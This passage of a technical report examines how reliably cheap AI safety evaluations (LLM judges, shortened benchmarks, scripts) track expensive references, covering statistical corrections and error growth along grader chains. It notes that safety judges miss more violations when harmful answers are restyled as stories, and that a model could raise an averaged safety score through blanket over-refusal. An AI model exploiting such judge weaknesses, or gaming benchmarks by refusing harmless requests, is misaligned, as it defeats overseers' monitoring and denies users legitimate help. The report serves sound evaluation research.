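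A bigger reservation is that the reference was GPT-5, another AI model. The study shows that a small OpenAI model can predict a larger one's scores, which is useful to anyone who already trusts the larger model. But if both models overrate the same bad answers, they will agree just as closely, as the English HbA1c laboratories did.

Without any correction, the raw judge put about 91% of pairs in the right order on average, and correction improved the rankings slightly. Correction mattered more for estimating each configuration's average quality. When the estimates used the raw judge's scores, their 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. With the correction and a better way of calculating the intervals, about 95% of them contained it.

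Even the corrected judge overrated the configuration designed to be unhelpful by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That configuration still came last, so the error didn't change the ranking. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own work by about 0.065.

Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting 50 to 200 reference scores for each new configuration before reporting its average quality. If the errors don't average out to zero, the developer should recalibrate the judge or report only a ranking. Checking four new configurations takes 200 to 800 scores, which could easily exceed the original 250. The extra scores hardly matter when GPT-5 provides them, but if they came from a panel of toxicologists, they could take up most of the budget.

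### Shorter versions of safety benchmarks

A developer can also save money by asking fewer questions. The full benchmark then serves as the reference evaluation and a short version as the cheap procedure. To choose the questions, researchers have borrowed item response theory from the designers of school and university exams. It gives each model an ability θ, which on a safety benchmark means roughly how inclined the model is to answer safely. Each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The chance that a model passes a question is:

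P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes it 50% of the time, and a model with an ability of 2 passes it 88% of the time. A model with an ability of 3 passes it 98% of the time, so paying to ask it the question yields little information. The amount of information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the discrimination and P is the probability of passing. This is 1 for a model with an ability of 1 and 0.07 for one with an ability of 3. In an adaptive test, a program picks the most informative question for its current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats.

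For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Using the 134 models with a valid score on every question, they found that the benchmarks measure about three different things, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They then built a 25-question test for each and tried the tests on models they had not used to design them. The short tests ranked these models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89 (1 would be an identical ranking). For three individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to reach a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94, at 97 to 99% lower cost.

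Adaptive selection explains only part of these results. Random sets of 25 questions gave correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, and with 50 questions, random selection estimated the score as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. On most of them, adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90 with at least 80% fewer questions, and on one it needed only 6 questions out of 5,694. On two of the six, random questions did as well or better. Safety benchmarks seem to contain a lot of repetition, and almost any sensible way of shortening them will save money.

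Even a correlation above 0.90 doesn't show that a short test can rank similar models correctly. Spagliardi and colleagues tested their method on ten models at a time. If each model swapped places with its neighbour in the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.94. A short test can pick out the careless models in a large group, but it may not show whether a new version is safer than the last one.

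The full benchmarks are also a weak reference. Automatic graders score all eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, and for two of them the grader just searches for set phrases. The delegation chain runs from the short test to the full benchmark and ends there, because nobody in these studies connected the full benchmark to anything more trustworthy. The researchers write that reproducing a benchmark with fewer questions doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or that the same questions will stay informative for future models. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they add that future models will need their own calibration and validation.

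They also warn against averaging the benchmarks into a single safety score. Models that did well on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore raise its model's average by making it refuse more requests, whether harmful or not.

### Safety judges and changes of style

A safety judge should give the same verdict when an answer's wording changes but its content doesn't. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four safety judges on AI answers that another model had rewritten in different styles. A person confirmed that the rewriting had almost never changed whether an answer was harmful. When the answers read like stories, the share of violations missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points for three of the judges, and the fourth raised more false alarms. Bullet points made all four slightly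 more accurate.

Changes of this size can reverse a ranking. The AI judge in the toxicology example catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. Suppose model B gives dangerous help in 4% of conversations and writes plainly, so the judge flags 8.4% of its conversations. Model A gives dangerous help in 5% but writes like a novelist, which lowers the share of its violations that the judge catches by 24 points, to 66%. The judge will then flag about 8.1% of A's conversations, so A will look safer than B even though it gives dangerous help more often.

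Newer judges may be steadier. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by changing the layout, wording and length of answers. The judges were largely robust on two safety benchmarks that call for a yes-or-no verdict. They did worse when grading school essays from 1 to 6, and no judge was reliable on everything. On most benchmarks, extra spaces and blank lines reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did.

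These results are hard to rely on because the samples were tiny, with 10 items for three of the benchmarks and 16 for the fourth. A judge that gets all ten right could still have a true accuracy of around 70%. On the fourth benchmark, which uses records of AI agents carrying out tasks, Dev and colleagues edited 16 records to contain violations. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five, and the other three judges missed two each.

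Judges have done worst on outputs produced when somebody was trying to trick a model into giving forbidden help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 such outputs from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some topics nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

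The title exaggerates how bad these judges would be in ordinary use. To save labelling time, the researchers kept only outputs that another judge had flagged. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left mostly hard cases. But outputs like these are common in red-teaming, and the judges' errors also distorted comparisons between attacks. In one set of results, the attack that seemed the most successful became the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

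### Which claims have survived

The table sets these results against the four kinds of claim that a certificate might support.

| Comparison | Ranking | Rate | Threshold | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tests and maintainers (METR) | Good for large differences | About 24 points too high | Wrong near the limit | A fail is usually right, a pass about half the time |
| Written biology tests and laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | Not tested | Probably much too high | Not tested | Not tested |
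| Cheap AI judge and GPT-5 (Landesberg and Narayan) | 94% of pairs on average | Good after correction, with one large failure | Not tested | Not tested |
| Short and full benchmarks (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | Good for large differences | Fairly good for the benchmark's own score | Not tested | Not tested |
| Safety judges and people, on flagged outputs (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | Reversed in one case | Too many attacks counted as successes | Not tested | Close to chance |

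Cheap evaluations have matched expensive ones best when ranking models, but their rankings become unreliable when the models perform similarly or when a judge makes different errors on different models. Their estimates of a rate have matched only where researchers corrected them with reference scores, and then only for systems that resembled the ones in the calibration set.

None of these studies was designed to test a pass or fail threshold, which developers need to decide on a release. In METR's data, the average model passed the tests on a little over half of the problems, but its corrected merge rate was about a third, so a 50% threshold would give opposite answers depending on the evaluation. A proper test would need an expensive evaluation of each of several models, with some above the threshold and some below it.

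Single verdicts from cheap evaluations have mostly failed to match those from expensive ones. The main exception is a failed code test on SWE-bench Verified, but the evidence for that covers only 27 problems.

Agreement also seems to depend heavily on the choice of reference. It was highest where the reference was a longer version of the same test or a larger model from the same company, and much lower where the reference came from a maintainer, a human labeller or a laboratory. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the reference was the cause, but a developer should be wary of a high agreement figure when the two evaluations could easily make the same mistakes.

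## How many expensive judgments does it take to certify a cheap procedure?

A high agreement rate can mislead even if the reference is always right. In the toxicology example, the AI judge agreed with the panel on 94% of 500 conversations, 100 of which were violations. Another judge could reach 94% by missing 30 violations and raising no false alarms. Its estimate of the violation rate would be 14%, when the true rate is 20%. A judge that caught every violation but raised 30 false alarms would also agree 94% of the time, and its estimate would be 26%.

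Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge's average can be wrong by as much as its rate of disagreement. At 94% agreement, the average can be 6 points too high or too low. Without further information, a developer can be sure which of two models is safer only if their true rates differ by more than 12 points.

High agreement is also easy to get when violations are rare. If 3% of a model's conversations are violations and a program flags 3% of conversations at random, the program will agree with the panel about 94% of the time. It will even get the overall violation rate right, but its flags won't help identify which conversations are violations. Low agreement, however, can be harmless. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, and it ranked ten leading models almost perfectly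 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 70B, a real model that judged with 79% accuracy, put them in the wrong order.

### Correcting with known error rates

It is much more useful to know the two kinds of error separately. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to use them in 1978, for medical screening tests. A judge's flags come partly from violations it catches and partly from acceptable outputs it flags by mistake. If θ is the true violation rate, then:

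flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the toxicology judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 8% of a new model's conversations. The corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator, by five times if J is 0.2.

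The developer has only estimates of the judge's error rates, so the corrected rate is uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here f is the flagged rate, n is the number of conversations the judge scored, Se and Sp are its sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable outputs and violations in the calibration set. The first term almost vanishes because the judge can score as many conversations as the developer likes. The other two shrink only if the panel labels more outputs. With 400 acceptable outputs and 100 violations, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.0%.

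Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most conversations are acceptable. The panel should therefore judge mostly acceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that would give about eight acceptable outputs for each violation, though this is only slightly better than the existing ratio of four to one. An even split would raise the standard error to 1.6 points.

The correction can also give impossible answers. If the judge flagged 4% of conversations, the formula would give a violation rate of −1.2%. Rounding this up to zero would make the model look perfectly safe, when the specificity estimate is probably wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate depended on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports corrected accuracies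 above 100% in 30 of 35 cases, and in 28 of those the entire confidence interval was above 100%. If the judge flags nothing, no correction can help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which a judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

The method works better with more labels and an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs and included the uncertainty in both error rates in the final interval. This correction assumes that the error rates were the same across all those pairs.

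### Correcting with a fresh sample

A developer can avoid that assumption by having the panel read a random sample of the new model's own conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain how to combine such a sample with a much larger number of cheap scores:

estimate = average cheap score over all items + average of (reference score − cheap score) over the calibration set

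Suppose the judge scores 100,000 of the new model's conversations and flags 8.0%. The panel reads 500 others, chosen at random from the same traffic, and finds 18 violations (3.6%). The judge flags 41 of those 500 (8.2%), so it overstates the rate by 4.6 points on this sample. The corrected estimate is 8.0 − 4.6 = 3.4%.

Prediction-powered inference requires no theory of why the judge makes mistakes. It does require that the calibration set and the larger set come from the same population. The variance has two parts:

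variance = (variance of the cheap scores)/N + (variance of the reference score minus the cheap score)/n

N is the number of cheap scores, and n is the number of items in the calibration set. With 100,000 cheap scores, the first part is negligible. The second depends mostly on how often the judge and the panel disagree. If they disagree on 27 of the 500 conversations, the standard error is about 1.0 point. If the developer ignored the judge and reported only the panel's 18 violations out of 500, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Using the judge makes this estimate less precise because its 27 disagreements with the panel outnumber the 18 violations the panel found.

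Later versions of the method solve this by giving the judge's scores a weight, which shrinks towards zero if the judge is uninformative. With the best weight and unlimited cheap scores, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what it would be with the panel's verdicts alone, where r is the correlation between the panel's verdicts and the judge's scores. The estimate is then as precise as one from 1/(1 − r²) times as many verdicts without the judge. With 100 verdicts, a correlation of 0.5 gives the precision of 133, and a correlation of 0.7 gives that of about 200. Matching the precision of 1,000 verdicts requires a correlation of about 0.95.

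In the example, r is 0.57, so the panel's 500 verdicts are worth about 740. The table compares the methods, each with 500 panel verdicts.

| Method | What the panel reads | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 400 acceptable outputs and 100 violations from earlier models | 1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 500 random conversations from the new model | 1.0 point |
| Panel alone | 500 random conversations from the new model | 0.8 points |
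| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 500 random conversations from the new model | 0.7 points |

Results on real data are similar. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) estimated the accuracy of image-recognition models as precisely as if it had used about 50% more labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when the labelled items are a random sample, even the unweighted method has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The paper also compares methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. With 40 to 50 human votes for calibration, the weighted method gave intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide for a chatbot's win rate. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information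 about the win rate.

Comparing two versions of one system can be even harder. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that both versions of an AI agent usually succeed and fail on the same tasks. The judge can help only with the few tasks where their results differ, unless it tends to make the same mistakes on both versions.

### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no better at its task than the model is at its own, no correction can make the expensive labels worth more than twice as many. Their theorem has four assumptions:

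- The reference and the judge both give yes-or-no scores.
- The correction is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The labelled items are a random sample, and the correction uses only the scores, not the content of the items.
- The judge agrees with the reference at least half the time, but no more often than the model earns a score of 1.

On a safety test, a score of 1 means the output was safe, so the last assumption holds if the judge makes errors at least as often as the model commits violations. In the example, the judge is wrong about 5% of the time and the model commits violations about 3.5% of the time, so the limit applies. It will apply to most safety tests of ordinary traffic, because violations there are usually rarer than a judge's mistakes.

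The proof has two steps. The first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. Dorner and colleagues calculate this bound with three unknowns, the model's true score and the judge's two error rates, and find that it equals the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight. No unbiased method can have lower variance, so the gain is at most 1/(1 − r²).

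The second step shows that r² can't exceed one half under the last assumption. It expresses r² in terms of the judge's agreement, its error rates and the model's score. r² is then checked at every point where it could reach a maximum. The highest value comes from a judge that catches every violation and raises as many false alarms as there are violations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are violations, and the judge flags those 100 plus 100 acceptable ones. The panel doesn't need to read the conversations the judge passes, and each flagged conversation has an even chance of being a violation. The judge's verdicts therefore remove about half of the original uncertainty, so each panel label is worth almost exactly two labels without the judge.

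In their tests, the gain was usually below this limit of two. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, it exceeded two only when the model being judged was the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

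Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. The gain then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model 5% less accurate than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Analysing MMLU's 57 subjects separately also made little difference. When Claude judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in six of them.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's judges are much better, but the limit depends on the judge's error rate relative to the model's. If the judge makes a fifth as many errors as the model, the limit rises from two to ten. A developer could raise the limit by testing with prompts designed to break the model. If 30% of the outputs were violations and the judge kept its error rates, 500 panel verdicts would be worth about 1,750. But those error rates might rise, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did badly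 on this kind of output.

The panel could also read fewer items in that case. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the share of items that should go to the expensive rater. If a panel verdict cost 1,000 times as much as a judge's, the panel should read about 2% of the outputs. The paper also shows that it can help to send the panel the items the judge is most likely to get wrong. This helps most when some items are much harder to judge than others, and the developer has to be able to tell which ones.

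Another way around the limit is to accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the violation rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This stops a few unlucky labels from producing absurd results. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it treated outputs separately according to the judge's confidence. If the true error rates lie outside the chosen range, the estimate will be wrong, and more cheap scores can't fix it.

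### Certifying a low violation rate

Developers often need to show only that the violation rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on violations into a limit on flags, then lowers the flag limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. This keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model at roughly 5%. With the toxicology judge and its 500 calibration conversations, a 5% limit on violations becomes a 7.5% limit on flags. The new model would fail because 8% of its conversations were flagged, even though its estimated violation rate is 3.5%.

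The judge cannot certify a limit of 1% violations with this calibration set. To pass, a model would need fewer than 4.1% of its conversations flagged, but the judge flags about 5% even when the model is perfectly safe. The calibration set would need roughly 1,750 acceptable outputs to give a perfectly safe model even a 50% chance of passing. The panel could certify the limit without the judge by reading 299 random conversations and finding no violations, since a model with a 1% violation rate has only a 5% chance of producing 299 acceptable ones.

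Feng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both work out when a corrected judge beats the panel alone for the same number of labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the toxicology judge beats the panel only if more than about 7.6% of conversations are violations. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena beat human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini beat human votes alone.

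The problem is much worse for rare violations. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the developer has estimated the judge's specificity at 0.95 from 400 acceptable outputs. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is 13 times the rate the developer wants to measure. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 260,000 acceptable outputs. The panel alone could reach the same standard error with 4,000 random conversations. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight would save only about 60 of those 4,000, because the correlation between the judge and the panel is 0.12.

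The judge is more useful as a filter. Out of 100,000 conversations with 100 violations, it would flag about 5,085, including 90 of the violations. If the panel read 1,000 of the flagged conversations, it would find about 18 violations. The developer could then estimate that the judge catches violations in 0.09% of all conversations, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. That estimate leaves out the 10 violations the judge missed, which are among the almost 95,000 conversations it passed.

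To put an upper limit on the judge's miss rate, the developer has to run the judge on confirmed violations. A judge that misses 1% of violations has a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row. So if the judge catches all of about 300 confirmed violations, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. If it misses one, the developer needs 473 confirmed violations to reach the same conclusion.

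| To show a miss rate below | Violations needed if the judge misses none | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At a violation rate of 0.1%, the panel would have to read about 300,000 random conversations to find 300 violations, so the developer would probably have to use artificial violations, which may not be commutable.

Some researchers are trying to estimate the rates of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) combines a small batch of labels with a large unlabelled scan, and its estimates matched direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000 outputs. Some of the other methods it tested gave estimates that were far too low when they had hardly sampled the relevant outputs, or far too high when one rare failure happened to appear in the sample.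 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies specific outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One of its methods splits a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. These methods could greatly reduce the number of outputs a developer has to sample, but somebody still has to recognise a violation when it appears.

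### Certifying once or correcting every result

With the Rogan-Gladen correction, a developer can measure the judge's errors once and then run the judge alone on later models. Lee and colleagues show that this still works if the violation rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. With prediction-powered inference, the panel has to read a sample from every new model, so it corrects each result rather than certifying the judge to run alone.

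Certifying once helps with rankings because judging errors common to both models cancel out. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the results can be badly wrong if a judge's error rates differ between the models. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from a harder version of MMLU. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two AI judges, without correction, put it about 12 points behind. Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded a tie.

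Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler measured the judges' error rates separately for each model, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about 100 points wide. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference gave the right winner but overestimated the winner's lead at 13 to 15 points. In mathematics, the judges' error rates on the two models were not detectably different, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a deficit of 6 to 9 points for Gemma.

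Neither a better formula nor more labels from the old model will solve this. Fiedler proves that if a developer reuses one model's labels for another in prediction-powered inference, the method reduces to the Rogan-Gladen estimator, with the same division by J. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger calibration sample would narrow the interval around its corrected result, but that the researchers would still have to assume the error rates carried over.

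Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model before sharing error rates between them, which takes many panel verdicts. Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% on one model and 8% on another, a difference that reversed the ranking in an earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the panel would have to read more than 1,000 acceptable outputs from each model. Checking three models would take over 3,000 verdicts, enough to correct the results of six new models directly at 500 verdicts each. Certifying once therefore saves money only if the judge's error rates hold for more than six new models.

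## How do errors grow down a chain of evaluations?

In the toxicology example, the developer checked the AI judge against the panel but checked the script only against the judge. The script can inherit the judge's errors, as the bakery's scale inherited the error in the technician's weight. The script's record shows only how often it differed from the judge. To find out how far the script might be from the panel, the developer has to combine the errors from both comparisons, and the total depends on whether those errors are related.

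### Combining uncertainties

Suppose all three levels estimate the violation rate of the same model. The panel's estimate has a standard uncertainty (roughly, a typical error) of 3 percentage points. Checking the judge against the panel adds another 4 points, and checking the script against the judge adds 5. If the three errors are independent, some will push the estimate up while others push it down, so they partly cancel. Metrologists therefore square the uncertainties, add them, and take the square root:

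√(3² + 4² + 5²) = √50 ≈ 7.1 points

The JCGM (2008) gives this rule in its guide to measurement uncertainty, along with a version for errors that are related. When the errors simply add up, as they do here, the general formula is:

u² = (sum of all uᵢ²) + 2 × (sum of r × uᵢ × uⱼ over all pairs)

Here uᵢ is the uncertainty from one link and r is the correlation between the errors of two links. If every correlation is 0.5, the total uncertainty is 9.8 points. If every correlation is 1, none of the errors cancel and the total is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 points.

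Errors in a chain of graders can easily all go in the same direction. If the panel lets some borderline answers through, the judge lets through a few that the panel would have flagged, and the script is more lenient still, each level misses more violations than the one before. A true violation rate of 20% could be measured as 17% by the panel, 13% by the judge and 8% by the script. A developer who knows about such a bias should correct for it. The JCGM's guide advises against widening the uncertainty to cover a known error left in the result.

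The guide's example of shared error uses ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each. A technician calibrates all ten against one standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and connects them in a row. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the whole row. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because if the standard is slightly off, all ten resistors are off by the same amount. Similarly, averaging ten scripts that were all tuned to one AI judge reduces the scripts' own errors but not the judge's.

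According to the JCGM, laboratories at the lower levels of a calibration chain often assume that their reference standards are exact because a national laboratory calibrated them. This does little harm if the reference is much more accurate than the instrument it is used to calibrate, and metrologists have a traditional rule for how much more accurate it should be.

### The 4:1 ratio

Under the traditional rule, a reference should be at least four times as accurate as whatever people check against it. If a scale's own uncertainty is 4 g and the reference weight's is 1 g, the combined uncertainty is 4.12 g, only 3% more than the scale's own. A reference no more accurate than the scale would add 41%.

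The rule also explains why long chains work so well in physical measurement. If each level is four times as accurate as the one below, even an endless series of levels above the scale adds only 3.3%. Morehouse's *NCSLI 2024 Decision Rules* (2024), a presentation by a company that calibrates force-measuring equipment, lists typical uncertainties for such a chain:

| Level | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|
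| NIST | 0.0004–0.0005% |
| Morehouse's reference laboratory | 0.0008% |
| Accredited calibration supplier | 0.02% |
| Working standards | 0.1% |
| Measurement in the field | 0.5% |

Each figure includes the uncertainty from the levels above. With perfect working standards, the field uncertainty would still be 0.49%.

*What the 4:1 Calibration Ratio Was Meant to Do*, by the calibration company SIMCO, describes the ratio as a safeguard from a time when few people calculated uncertainty formally. A US military standard adopted it in 1988. Four years later, NIST began to change how uncertainty was calculated, as Song (1997) recounts in *The Guidelines for Expressing Measurement Uncertainties and the 4:1 Test Uncertainty Ratio*. Laboratories had often added uncertainties and reported three standard deviations, but now they took the square root of the sum of their squares and reported two standard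 deviations. With the 3, 4 and 5 points above, the reported figure would fall from 36 points to 14. Many laboratories' stated uncertainties fell by half or more, and their accuracy ratios rose, although their measurements were no better.

AI evaluators can rarely meet a 4:1 accuracy ratio, however they calculate it. METR's code maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, so they were far from four times as accurate as the automated tests.

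The ratio also gives less protection when graders return a verdict instead of a number. Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of items and a script differs from the judge on 8%, independently of whether the judge is right. The script will be wrong on 9.7% of items, 21% more than if the judge had been perfect. The two errors cancel only when they fall on the same item, which seldom happens when both are rare.

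### Pass or fail graders

The developer can calculate what happens to sensitivity and specificity along the chain. Let S₁ be the share of the panel's violations that the judge flags, and F₁ the share of acceptable outputs it flags by mistake. S₂ and F₂ are the same shares for the script, with the judge's verdicts taken as correct. Now assume that the script's chance of flagging a conversation depends only on the judge's verdict. The script can flag a violation either because the judge flagged it and the script agrees, or because the judge missed it and the script departs from the judge:

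share of violations flagged = S₁S₂ + (1 − S₁)F₂

The same reasoning applies to acceptable outputs:

share of acceptable outputs flagged = F₁S₂ + (1 − F₁)F₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

(S₁ − F₁) × (S₂ − F₂)

Each bracket is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the J by which the single-link correction divides. So J multiplies down the chain.

In the toxicology example, the judge's J is 0.85. Suppose the script flags 80% of what the judge flags and 10% of what the judge passes, which gives it a J of 0.70 against the judge. Measured against the panel, the script's J is 0.595. It catches 73% of violations and correctly passes 86.5% of acceptable outputs, compared with 80% and 90% when measured against the judge.

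The next table gives the last grader's sensitivity and specificity against the top reference when every link has the same error rates in both directions.

| Links | 99% at each link | 95% at each link | 90% at each link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

Ten links that are each 90% accurate do little better than a grader that flags at random, which would score 50%. Three such links already reduce J to 0.51, so when the developer corrects the measured flag rate, any error in it nearly doubles.

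Extra links can still help if each one is much more accurate than a direct comparison would be. Three links at 95% accuracy are together slightly more accurate than a single link at 85%.

It makes sense to plan a chain from the bottom up, starting with the accuracy the final decision needs. In its handbook on the risk of wrong decisions from measurements, NASA ties the acceptable risk at every level of calibration to how well the finished item has to perform. If a release decision needs 90% sensitivity and specificity and the chain has three links, each link needs about 96.4% for both.

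All of this assumes that the script's mistakes don't depend on the panel's verdict once we know the judge's. But the judge might miss a dangerous answer because the danger is spread over several harmless-looking sentences, and a script that searches for telltale phrases would probably miss it too. The answers the judge wrongly flags might be full of alarming chemical names, which the script would also flag. In both cases the script repeats the judge's mistakes and disagrees with the panel more often than the formula predicts. A script that caught what the judge missed would do better than predicted.

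### Bounds that need no independence

The developer can work out the best and worst cases without assuming anything about how the errors are related. Suppose 100 of 500 conversations contain violations. The judge flags 110 conversations (90 violations and 20 false alarms) and passes 390. The script flags 88 of the 110 that the judge flagged and 39 of the 390 that it passed.

In the worst case, the 22 conversations that only the judge flags are all violations and the 39 that only the script flags are all acceptable, so the script catches 68 violations. In the best case, the 22 include all 20 of the judge's false alarms and only 2 violations, and the 39 include the 10 violations that the judge missed, so the script catches 98. The script's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 98%, and its specificity anywhere from about 85% to 93%. Comparing the script with the judge on more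 conversations wouldn't narrow these ranges.

The total disagreement between the two ends of a chain is never more than the sum of the disagreements between neighboring evaluations. This is because if the script and the panel differ on a conversation, the judge must differ from one of them. The judge differs from the panel on 6% of conversations and the script differs from the judge on 12.2%, so the script differs from the panel on at most 18.2%.

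This holds only if all the comparisons use the same items, or random samples from the same population. If the panel and judge scored conversations from last year's model, but the judge and script scored conversations from this year's, the two percentages can't be added.

When violations are rare, a grader can agree with the panel on almost every conversation and still be useless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are violations. A judge that passes everything disagrees with the panel on only 1% of them but misses every violation. A script that flags 100 acceptable conversations disagrees with the judge on 1%. Another grader could flag the same 100 conversations as the script, plus 100 more acceptable ones. Each grader in this chain agrees with the previous one on 99% of conversations, yet the last flags 200 conversations and catches no violations. For rare harms, the developer needs the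 error rate on violations at each link.

### Agreement between neighbours and agreement between ends

People often report agreement as a correlation, particularly when graders give scores or rank models. It is tempting to think that if A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, then A must correlate strongly with C. The lowest possible correlation between A and C is:

r(AB) × r(BC) − √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)]

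| Correlation at each of two links | Lowest possible correlation between the ends |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |

One can picture the correlation between two evaluations as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so a correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C can be up to 52° apart, which means their correlation is at least 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, the two angles can add up to slightly more than a right angle, so A and C may have no positive correlation. With three links of 0.9, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.22.

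This can happen with ordinary data. Suppose the panel scores how dangerous an answer is, the judge's score is an equal mix of danger and length, and the script measures only length. If danger and length are unrelated, the judge correlates about 0.71 with both the panel and the script, but the script's correlation with the panel is zero.

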